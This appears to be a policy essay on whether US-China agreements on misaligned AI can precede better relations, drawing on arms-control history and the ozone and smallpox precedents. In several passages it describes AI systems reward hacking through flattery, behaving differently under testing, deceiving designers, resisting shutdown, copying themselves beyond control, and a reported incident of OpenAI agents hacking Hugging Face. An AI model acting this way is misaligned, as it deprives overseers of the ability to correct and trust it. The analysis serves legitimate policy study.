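# Whether the Shared Risk of Misaligned AI Lets Hostile States Reach Agreements Without First Improving Relations

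## The rule that arms control follows better relations, and the proposed exception for AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and are military and economic rivals. Some researchers and diplomats believe that the most advanced AI systems could escape human control and harm every country, whichever one built them. They want Washington and Beijing to agree on rules for these systems. The question is whether the two governments could commit to such rules while they are still hostile over Taiwan, trade and advanced computer chips, or whether the hostility has to ease first.

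Tension between the United States and China has not eased much. Donald Trump called Xi Jinping a friend when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Only days earlier, Washington had widened its curbs on Chinese access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry was threatening countermeasures, as China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported. Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued after the meeting, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Taiwan remained "a central security flashpoint", according to *Let's race, not wrestle* (2026), a report on an earlier summit. The disputes also make one another worse. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an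 AI Race*, expect a race for better AI to make war over the island more likely.

Rapprochement is an easing of political hostility between states. A single deal is not rapprochement, and neither is a friendly meeting between two leaders whose governments continue to restrict each other's trade.

### Why many strategists expect hostility to defeat arms control

Arms control means limits or rules on weapons agreed between states that may fight each other. It covers much more than disarmament. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, includes restrictions on developing, testing, deploying and transferring weapons, and softer steps such as exchanging information.

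The best-known case against arms control comes from Colin Gray, a strategist whose work influenced the Pentagon for decades. In *House of Cards* (1992), he described what he called the arms control paradox. The more two states want to fight each other, the less either wants serious limits on its weapons. He concluded, borrowing a phrase from the columnist George Will, that agreements are "either impossible or unimportant".

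Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, quotes Ronald Reagan's explanation of why states arm: "we're armed because we mistrust each other", and not the other way round. If Reagan was right, a government that expects an attack will not give up the weapons it would need to meet one, and it will suspect the other side of signing only in order to cheat. States would therefore be unable to agree on a worthwhile limit while the fear lasts, and would not need one once it was gone. Trachtenberg points out that Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, yet the United States neither wants nor needs an arms control agreement with either of them. A British warhead can destroy a city as surely as a Russian one, but the United States has a different view of what each owner might do with it.

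The suspicion of cheating has some basis. In *No Losers*, Perkovich, who supports arms control, grants that Russia deployed a missile that a 1987 treaty forbade. He adds that the United States has a habit of walking out of agreements. It left a treaty on missile defences in 2002 while Russia was complying with it. Either government can find grounds in this history to doubt that the other will keep an agreement.

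Gray drew his evidence from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and from the Soviet-American talks on strategic weapons that began in 1969. In *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, a tribute to Gray, Payne (2020) cites Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who said in 1994 that the political relationship "drove the success or failure of arms control" far more than the reverse. The newest restatement, *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), reviews a century of cases and rejects the hope that negotiating will by itself make enemies friendlier. Payne, Trachtenberg and Dodge all write for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that Payne co-founded, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

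More telling support comes from Rumer (2018), who wanted the treaties to survive. Rumer's essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *A Farewell to Arms . . . Control*, called arms control "a continuation of politics" and used the American-Soviet and American-Russian record to show it. The first treaties to cap strategic missiles and missile defences came in 1972, after President Nixon had made overtures to Moscow. Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a successor, SALT II, in June 1979, but Carter shelved it after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of that year. Talks on medium-range missiles broke down in the early 1980s when the Soviet delegation walked out. Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and within six years the two sides had abolished a whole class of missiles, cut conventional forces in Europe and agreed to reduce their strategic arsenals.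 President Obama's "reset" with Russia produced one more treaty, New START, in 2010. When relations soured again, Vladimir Putin turned down Obama's offer of further talks.

Rumer's history also illustrates the "unimportant" half of the paradox. The George W. Bush administration justified leaving the missile-defence treaty partly by arguing that the United States and Russia were no longer adversaries and so had no reason to limit each other.

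Arms control has closely, though not perfectly, followed political relations. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers to the edge of nuclear war, and the following year they agreed to set up a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin. By 1985 relations had become so bad that both sides returned to negotiations, though the talks made little progress before Gorbachev. Fear of a common disaster, then, can lead enemies to negotiate and to set up a hotline, but it has much less often led them to agree on new limits on their weapons. The nearest case in Rumer's account is SALT II, which the two leaders signed as relations were worsening. The treaty never came into force, though both governments kept to its limits for most of the 1980s.

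Trachtenberg puts more weight on ambition than on fear. In his view, China and Russia are building up their forces to displace the United States as the leading power, and they will not trade that aim for stability. This matters for AI because a frightened rival might accept limits once it felt safer or faced a danger unrelated to its enemy's plans, while an ambitious one would accept only limits that left its ambitions intact.

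Not everyone accepts the rule. Perkovich argues that pursuing restraint can itself help improve relations, so that each strengthens the other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage among the aims governments have when they negotiate, and a state can pursue the last two with an enemy.

### A danger that does not depend on anyone's intentions

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) listed four dangers from AI that recur in the policies of very different governments: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with making biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. The proposed exception concerns only the fourth, which can cause harm without anyone intending it, while the first three mostly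 involve someone who means harm. The Centre called this last danger the most debated of the four.

The shared risk stems from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Misalignment can arise in ordinary training. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they reward a system for something they can measure, and the system learns whatever earns the reward. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) gives the example of a chatbot with a device that monitors how happy its user is. The chatbot learns to flatter the user, although the developers wanted the user to be content.

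Rendall and colleagues describe a less visible difficulty: many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, so developers may find out which goal a system has only after they release it. Testing before release is less helpful because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and some change their behaviour in response.

This fault is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it is a serious worry in a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet. One way to reach it would be to use AI to do AI research. AI agents already play a large part in building the next generation of AI, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, AI could improve very fast.

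A misaligned superintelligence could cause a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Switching the system off may not work, because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources. A sufficiently capable one would therefore have reason to spread copies of itself or talk people into leaving it on. It would not need to be malicious or conscious to do this. Rendall and colleagues borrow Stephen Hawking's comparison to an engineer whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill, even though the engineer bears the ants no ill will.

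How likely any of this is remains in dispute. AI agents have already broken rules to earn reward, and Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is evidence of misalignment in systems well short of superintelligence, but it does not show how much worse the problem would get. In a 2023 survey, forty percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

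This danger is interesting for arms control theory because, unlike the threat a government sees in a warhead, it does not depend on who holds the technology. An uncontrolled superintelligence built in Shanghai would be as dangerous to Shanghai as to San Francisco. Rendall and colleagues conclude that "[n]o state has an interest in its rivals losing control" of such a system.

### Two kinds of agreement

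Calls for cooperation on AI conflate safety measures with capability limits, which require very different sacrifices from a government. A safety measure is an agreed step that lowers risk without capping what a state may build. A capability limit is an agreed cap on how powerful a state's AI systems may be, or an agreed halt to building more powerful ones.

Most of the proposals addressed to Washington and Beijing are safety measures. In *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) recommends joint research, incident reporting, and red-team testing, in which experts attack a system to find its faults. The two countries could do all of this without having any laws in common. Wong wants a joint committee to keep an up-to-date list of warning signs, such as a system's attempts to gain power. The Geneva Centre favours testing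 systems before release and reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Capability limits also have advocates. Some of the writers whom Rendall and colleagues survey want international restrictions on superintelligence or a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI. A safety measure can easily look like such a limit. For example, the Geneva Centre reports growing agreement on a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetical operations in training. Systems above the threshold would receive closer scrutiny, but companies could still build them. Governments could use the same number as a ceiling, but that would require them to give up far more.

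The risk of relying on a rival is clearest in verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A state that shares its safety research with a rival who shares little in return usually loses little, but a state that halts its best AI project on the strength of a promise could lose its whole lead if the rival carries on in secret. Inspectors can count missiles and planes, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and measure. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests that each side could track the other's use of computing power, which powerful AI needs in great quantity. Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions on computing power would work indefinitely, because better algorithms will probably let developers reach superintelligence on widely available hardware.

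Gray's followers do not object to hostile governments talking. Trachtenberg approves of regular communication with Moscow and Beijing and objects only when officials turn it into negotiation and expect results. A safety channel between two hostile governments would be weak evidence for an AI exception to Gray's rule, because Washington and Moscow had already set one up in 1963. A verified limit on AI capabilities, agreed by governments that still feared each other, would be strong evidence.

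### The argument for an exception, premise by premise

Writers who expect AI to be an exception to the rule tend to argue by comparison. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, points out that states with different world views have tackled ozone depletion and the spread of infectious disease. He infers that rivals who see the same threat may need no further reason to come "to the table". Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, would treat AI safety as a shared goal "much like nuclear reactor safety or pandemic surveillance". Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* cites the Cold War, when both superpowers understood that a nuclear launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating. Greminger infers only that rivals may be willing to talk, which is well short of reaching an agreement. The stronger conclusion,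 that hostile states could agree on serious restraint, needs five premises.

1. The rule holds because the harm that each state fears comes from its rival's intentions. Reagan's remark expresses the idea, and the absence of treaties with Britain and France supports it. If mistrust of intentions is the obstacle, it should matter much less where the danger has some other source. The main objection is that hostility does further damage. It makes each side doubt that the other will keep its word, whatever the agreement is about.

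2. Misaligned AI would harm its builder and everyone else, whatever anyone intended. This is the claim that puts AI beside ozone depletion and disease. Against it stands the fact that a superintelligence whose builders did keep control of it could be a formidable weapon. A rival would then have two dangers to fear from the same machine, and one of them would be of the old kind.

3. Governments can recognise this. The Geneva Centre takes heart from the fact that uncontrollable AI already appears in national threat assessments. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful. They think that policymakers who have never met a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and a government that did believe in the danger would still have to judge whether its rival did.

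4. The common interest outweighs what either side could gain by racing. Brundage and Werner regard it as obvious that both countries want the human race to survive, and Babic and Wong (2026) hold that countries can gain more by cooperating on AI than by working alone. The objection concerns relative gains, that is, what a state gains compared with what its rival gains. A leader who thinks that second place means subjection may prefer to gamble on catastrophe. Greminger himself quotes Trump on the AI race: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

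5. The two sides can agree on restraint over the dangerous systems without giving up military strength that they need. Castro assumes something like this when he expects the competition for more capable AI to go on alongside cooperation against accidents. The difficulty is that AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses, as Brundage and Werner concede. The systems most likely to escape control may also be the ones that armed forces most want.

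If all five premises are true, an agreement on AI need not wait for better relations, though some agreements depend on fewer of the premises than others. To open an incident channel or pool alignment research, a government has to believe little more than that the danger is real and that both countries face it, because it gives up neither its lead nor its weapons. A capability limit requires all five premises and a workable method of verification.

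## What separates a shared danger from an adversary's weapon

The argument for an AI exception puts misaligned AI in the same class as ozone depletion and infectious disease. Greminger's list of shared threats also includes climate change and nuclear proliferation. These dangers have less in common than the list suggests. No government wants a new strain of influenza, but the nuclear powers that oppose proliferation all keep their own warheads. Greminger also writes that "no responsible country wants to unleash catastrophic risk". That is probably true, but a country may still run such a risk to get something it wants.

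Four questions help to tell these dangers apart.

1. Does the harm depend on anyone's hostile intent? If it does, the danger shrinks as relations improve, and Gray's paradox applies.
2. Does the harm fall on all the parties alike? A government can live with a danger that would mostly hurt its rival.
3. Do the parties themselves cause it? If they do, each has to change its own behaviour and rely on the other to do the same.
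4. Does the activity that causes it bring the causer a private benefit? Nobody gained from the thinning of the ozone layer, but companies gained from selling the chemicals responsible. The bigger the benefit, the more restraint costs.

| Danger | Does it depend on hostile intent? | Does it fall on all alike? | Do the parties cause it? | Does the causer benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | No | Yes | No | No |
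| Natural pandemic | No | Roughly, though some countries cope better | No, though a state can make it worse by hiding an outbreak | Hardly |
| Ozone depletion | No | Broadly | Yes | Yes, commercially |
| Accidental nuclear launch | No | No, it is worst for the target and, after retaliation, for the launcher | Yes | Yes, because missiles that are ready to fire deter attack |
| Deliberate nuclear attack | Yes | No, the attacker aims it at one side | Yes | Yes, if the attacker gets what it wants |
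| Misaligned superintelligence | No | Yes, if the catastrophe is worldwide | Yes | Yes, commercially and militarily, for as long as control lasts |

An asteroid is the simplest case of a shared danger. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses the example of YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a two percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Nobody had sent YR4 or profited from its approach. Even so, how widely an asteroid does harm depends on its size. YR4 was big enough to destroy a city but not a civilisation, so a country far from the point of impact would have had little to fear.

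A misaligned superintelligence resembles a large asteroid in that it could do terrible damage without intending any, and the damage would not stop at a border. But it also resembles a weapons programme, because rival states would build it themselves to get ahead of each other. Their rivalry could also make the catastrophe more likely, whereas it has no effect on the chance of an asteroid strike. Rendall and colleagues argue that very capable AI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so a race would take time and money away from safety research.

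Some writers, including Yang (2026) in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, compare AI to a germ. Yang points out that, unlike most AI risk, nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states, sit in known places and are controlled through chains of command. AI models spread easily between countries. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many different models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. A fault in one of them could cause trouble in American companies as well as Chinese ones. The comparison describes well how harm from AI might spread, but it is misleading about where the harm comes from. A government gives up very little by fighting a natural virus, which nobody breeds to win customers or wars, whereas limiting AI could mean giving up a commercial or military advantage.

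Ozone depletion is a closer match than either, because the countries that suffered from it had also caused it. Their companies profited from selling refrigerants and spray-can propellants, while the damage to the ozone layer affected everyone. However, these chemicals added almost nothing to a country's military strength. A country that gave them up had to pay for substitutes, but it did not have to worry that a rival would keep making them and defeat it in a war.

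An accidental nuclear launch is even closer to misaligned AI in this respect. Nobody intends the accident, but the missiles exist because two states threaten each other, and they keep them ready because readiness has military value. The main difference is that an accidental launch would do most of its damage to the two enemies, while an uncontrolled superintelligence might harm everyone.

### Three dangers called "AI risk"

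Misalignment is only part of what people mean by "AI risk". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the threats to national security from AI into uncontrolled AI systems, rogue actors and rival states. The proposed exception is about the shared danger of uncontrolled AI.

Misuse by third parties, such as terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon, depends on hostile intent, but not that of either government. Analysts told ABC News that AI-assisted terrorist attacks could endanger both the United States and China (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues think that all nations have an interest in keeping advanced AI chips away from such groups, much as they did in controlling uranium. The two countries share this danger too, but less reliably, because a terrorist group may hate only one of them and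 the other may be slow to act against it.

A rival's AI that works as intended is not a shared danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage it might bring. With what they call subnuclear dominance, a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, perhaps by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would also upset the nuclear balance. For instance, an AI system that could find every submarine in the ocean might leave a rival unable to strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Better alignment would not protect the weaker side, since an aligned system does what its owner wants.

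Diplomats can separate these dangers to some extent. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would confine American-Chinese talks to cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and failures of reliability, and leave out export controls. That seems sensible for the modest exchange of technical advice they have in mind. Separating the dangers would be much harder in an agreement that limited what a state may build, because one system can pose both the shared danger and the danger from a rival.

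Suppose an American laboratory is training a system called Juniper to automate AI research and then to plan cyber operations for the Pentagon. Officials in Beijing learn that the training will finish in June. Juniper may do what its makers want, in which case the United States may be able to switch off China's power grid and air defences by the autumn. It may instead pursue some other goal, copy itself beyond the laboratory's reach and threaten both countries. The chips, data and code are the same in both cases, and even the laboratory's engineers cannot be sure which outcome to expect.

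Suppose Chinese researchers discover a way to make systems like Juniper reliably obedient. If Beijing passes the method to Washington, it removes the danger the two countries share but also makes the Pentagon more likely to get a working weapon. Beijing would want to share the discovery only if it feared an uncontrolled Juniper more than an obedient one. Halting the project would remove both dangers, but a halt is a capability limit, which Washington would find far harder to accept than an exchange of research.

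Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about real projects. Rivals have a reason to stop a state's AI project whether or not the state can control the AI. Losing control would endanger every state, while a highly capable AI under one state's control would threaten the survival of that state's peers.

The danger of losing control of an AI and the danger of an adversary using it as a weapon may grow together. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when loss of control is most likely. If they are right, no government can pursue that advantage without also running the greatest risk of losing control. The link seems weaker for less capable systems. An AI that was merely very good at finding flaws in an enemy's software might help win a war without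 being remotely capable of permanently escaping human control.

### Is loss of control a new kind of risk?

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in a race to superintelligence: a rival might pull ahead, the race might set off a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but Rendall and colleagues consider the third new. They call any analysis that ignores possible loss of control "drastically incomplete".

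Their argument depends on who could win an arms race. In earlier arms races, any winner was a state. Scholars of international relations describe the world as an anarchy, meaning that no government stands above the states. A state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence might replace this anarchy with a hierarchy headed by itself. But if the AI escaped control, it might end up at the top instead, leaving the state that built it no better off than its rivals. Unlike a missile, which can also endanger its owner, a misaligned superintelligence would have reasons to deceive its designers and resist their attempts to correct it.

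This difference is real, but loss of control still has something in common with the risks of the nuclear age. The superpowers lived for decades with the possibility of an accidental nuclear war, which neither wanted and which might have destroyed both. Nuclear weapons therefore already posed a danger that required no hostile intent, but AI would be the first weapon that could become an independent power.

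Loss of control may also depend on political relations more than the comparison with an asteroid implies. Rendall and colleagues quote a scenario by Lukas Gloor in which an escaped AI sends its code and detailed engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. This is speculation, but such an offer would be more tempting in a hostile world than in a friendly one. Hostility could therefore make the danger harder to contain, even though it would not create it.

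In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, observes that arms control has dealt chiefly with states that threaten other states. AI risk includes such threats, which is a reason for caution about treating it as a separate case, but it also includes threats from non-state groups and from misalignment. Sullivan sees both challenges and opportunities for diplomacy in this mixture.

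Sullivan does not deny that misalignment is different, and Rendall and colleagues do not deny that the older risks remain. The argument depends on whether negotiators can deal with loss of control separately, and one of Sullivan's observations suggests that this will be difficult. He thinks the line between peaceful nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly straightforward, whereas a single AI model can both advance scientific research and help to kill people. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, made a related point to ABC News. She said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

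### When a rival might welcome an accident

Rendall and colleagues claim that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence specifically. This is hard to fault, because a government gains nothing from a rival's ruin if the same disaster ruins it too. They conclude that every state has an incentive to spread solutions to the alignment problem. As a precedent, they cite the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

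The precedent of nuclear warhead locks only partly supports sharing AI safety techniques with a rival. A lock made a Soviet warhead safer without making it more destructive, but a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the same precedent and warns that help with the safety of Chinese AI must not also advance its capabilities. It suggests that avoiding technical matters and concentrating on incident reporting and risk-management methods may be safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) is more open to technical exchange, and suggests that rivals could share techniques to stop an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval, so long as the techniques reduced the overall risk and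 revealed nothing sensitive.

The claim is much weaker for smaller accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a country that fails to regulate AI properly will suffer the resulting accidents "primarily locally". They compare civilian AI with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race for reactors, and local fears about safety held the industry back in many places. They conclude that countries have no straightforward reason to compete by neglecting safety. Their argument does not cover military AI or cyberattacks on other countries, and they accept that a government in a great-power conflict might in theory tolerate accidents at home to help its AI industry win.

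If an accident mainly hurts the country that caused it, the rival has little to fear and may have something to gain. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a mild example. The leading American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-source model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), this raised fears that American safeguards would drive customers to Chinese competitors.

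Chinese state media made use of the episode. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted experts who said the episode showed the value of China's vision of open, shared AI and who called for international cooperation against AI risks that cross borders. A Chinese company's reputation benefited after a serious accident at an American laboratory, though China's advantage came more from the American models' refusals than from OpenAI's loss of control. Nothing here suggests that Beijing had hoped for the accident.

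A government might go further and cause a rival's AI to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically attacking a data centre. Each government would then want its rival's most dangerous project to break down, provided the effects stayed within the data centre. A government would have to be confident that its sabotage would leave the system useless, not just damaged and harder to control.

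Many possible accidents, worse than a failed training run but short of the end of humanity, would hurt the builder most and others somewhat. Because models spread across borders, as Yang describes, an accident with a released model is less likely to stay in one country, though an accident inside a laboratory could remain local. It may be impossible to know in advance which kind of accident will happen, since the same fault could cause a small accident in one system and a catastrophe in a more capable successor.

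Researchers disagree about how much of the danger is worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that its true probability may be zero. They think an AI that took instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They acknowledge that some leading models have already behaved deceptively, but regard deception as an engineering problem. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that developers would catch a dangerous system in time. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most AI accidents will be local, and rivals will have far less reason to reach agreements on AI before improving relations.

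Astronomers settled whether the asteroid YR4 would hit by observing it for longer, which did not make a collision more likely. Researchers can learn much about misalignment from existing models, but they may get some evidence about superintelligence only by building systems closer to it, which could increase the danger. Governments may therefore have to decide on restraint before they know whether the shared danger is real.

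Local accidents also complicate even the least demanding kind of agreement, a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel is most useful if governments report small failures early, before the same fault appears in a more powerful system. But a rival can exploit those failures by winning over customers or learning where the other side's AI is weak. A government may therefore prefer to keep its own accidents quiet, even if it fully believes in the danger of a worldwide catastrophe.

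## Ozone depletion and disease: what hostile states agreed and why

Advocates of an AI agreement cite the ozone treaties more than any other precedent, and the treaties succeeded. Every country has joined them, production of the worst chemicals has almost stopped, and the ozone layer should recover in the second half of this century.

Most of those chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer screens out ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts.

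In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to do research and exchange information but set no limits. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, they agreed to freeze their production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels in 1989, then cut them by a fifth by 1993 and by half by 1998 (McDonald, 1989, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*). Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

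### Why the United States would have gained by acting alone

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates, in 1985 dollars, of what the Montreal Protocol was worth to Americans. The figures are taken from a table in Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft*.

| | The United States acts alone | All parties carry out the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
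| Benefits to the United States | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Net benefits | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 49% | 1.2% |

With no controls, the agency expected an ozone loss of 15.7 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by 2100. American cuts alone would have done almost nothing for the ozone layer in the long run, because other countries' emissions were growing. The benefits of the cuts would still have been about 65 times their cost, because they would have slowed the damage for decades and spared many Americans from cancer.

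The estimates depend on debatable assumptions about deaths as late as 2165, but officials at the time believed similar ones. According to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the president's Council of Economic Advisers was at first sceptical of regulating CFCs, but in May 1987 it concluded that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would bring benefits about a hundred times the cost. In June, Reagan overruled several cabinet members, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, who were trying to weaken the treaty.

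Sunstein concludes that the United States did better by cutting ozone-depleting chemicals, whatever other countries did. Ozone was therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Barrett puts more weight on enforcement, and especially on leakage, the movement of factories to countries that have not signed the treaty. The two accounts are compatible, because self-interest explains why the United States led, but some other countries would have cut less, or not at all, without a treaty.

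Cutting CFCs was cheap partly because companies were learning to replace them. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American manufacturers had quickly found other propellants. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had once dismissed the ozone theory as speculation, but in 1986, after progress on substitutes, it supported an international limit. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont could expect to sell replacements worldwide if other countries also had to give up CFCs. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that such advances made the treaty easier to reach. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, argues that Washington was exporting a level of protection it already enforced at home.

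Europeans noticed the advantage and suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. Britain, France and Italy, all allies of the United States, resisted the treaty hardest. Commercial interests divided the negotiators far more than the Cold War did. Robert Reinstein, an American negotiator, recalled a stalemate between Washington and the European Community over how to measure emissions, while the Soviet delegates were "pretty quiet", in an oral history for ADST, an association that records the memories of American diplomats. Reinstein and a European friend worked out a compromise over dinner, but neither was authorized to propose it, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do so.

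The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from most non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and they planned to extend the ban to goods such as refrigerators. In an April 1987 negotiating paper, the US Department of State explained that such rules would protect members from unfair competition and give others a reason to join. Reinstein had in mind South Korea, where a company that kept using CFCs could otherwise have made cheaper refrigerators and taken over the American market. He says that every country eventually joined and that members never had to impose the restrictions.

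Poor countries also needed an inducement to join. China and India had produced little of the pollution and wanted refrigerators. The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China held out for money. The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs* (1989) reported that in March 1989 China was proposing a fund, paid for by the rich producers, that would supply substitutes free of charge. The following year, members agreed to set up a fund, and China and India then joined.

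### What Moscow gave up, and whether Gorbachev mattered

The Soviet Union gave up little at first. In the spring of 1987, it, Japan and the European Community had opposed the second stage of cuts. The final text let a country finish plants it had begun building before 16 September 1987 and add their capacity to its allowance, if they were complete by the end of 1990. This suited the Soviet five-year plan. Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air* reported that the Soviet Union could go ahead with all its scheduled production through 1990.

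Both superpowers also protected a military use of halons, a related group of chemicals that put out fires in aircraft cockpits. Reinstein says the Soviets were very concerned about their military aircraft and the Americans shared this interest. One halon destroys about ten times as much ozone as the most common CFCs, yet the Protocol halved CFCs and only froze halons, starting in 1992. Another reason for this leniency was that halons lacked good alternatives. Members did not agree to phase out halons until 1990, and they made an exception for essential uses.

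Washington accepted the Montreal Protocol without inspections. Governments reported their own output to the United Nations, which kept the figures secret, and McDonald, writing two years after Montreal, had to use Soviet estimates from 1975. The risk was tolerable because cheating would have gained the Soviet government some cheap refrigerants but no military advantage over the United States. Anyone with the right instruments can also detect large-scale cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Beijing cracked down.

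The Soviet Union signed the Vienna Convention at once, before its relations with the United States had thawed. The conference opened on 18 March 1985, after years of preparation in one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev, whose rise led to the thaw, had been in power for only a week. He may have contributed to Soviet participation, but the thaw cannot explain the signature. However, the Convention required almost no sacrifice.

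The Protocol is harder to judge. Formal negotiations began in December 1986, after Reagan and Gorbachev had already met twice. At Montreal the Soviet delegates said officials in Moscow would have to study the text. The Soviet Union signed in late December 1987, three weeks after a summit in Washington where the two leaders agreed to abolish medium-range missiles. The summit's joint statement named the ozone layer as a subject for cooperation. Better relations may well have made it easier for Moscow to sign.

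But the thaw in relations probably affected when Moscow signed more than whether it did. According to Time, the chief Soviet delegate had predicted at Montreal, before the summit, that his country would approve the treaty, and the exception for new plants had removed most of the immediate cost. In March 1989, when relations were far warmer, the Soviet Union was still resisting faster cuts. Al Gore, then a senator, blamed its planning bureaucracy, which did not want to move production away from CFCs. Still, the Protocol is not a clear example of enemies agreeing to a costly limit, because relations were improving and the Soviet Union's early costs were small.

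### Smallpox: a joint campaign and a secret weapon

Hostile states together eradicated smallpox, the most common form of which killed about three in ten people who caught it. In 1958, Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating the disease at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Minneapolis. The Soviet Union had only just returned to the organisation after walking out in 1949. Soviet doctors had eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it in from Asia.

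The first campaign made slow progress, partly because Washington cared more about malaria. In 1967 WHO began an intensified programme under an American, Donald Henderson. More than 400,000 American troops were in Vietnam by then, and Moscow was arming the government they were fighting. The Soviet Union nevertheless supplied most of the donated vaccine, well over a billion doses between 1958 and 1979. The United States gave vaccine, money and staff, and led a campaign in about twenty countries of West and Central Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. WHO's members declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, five months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

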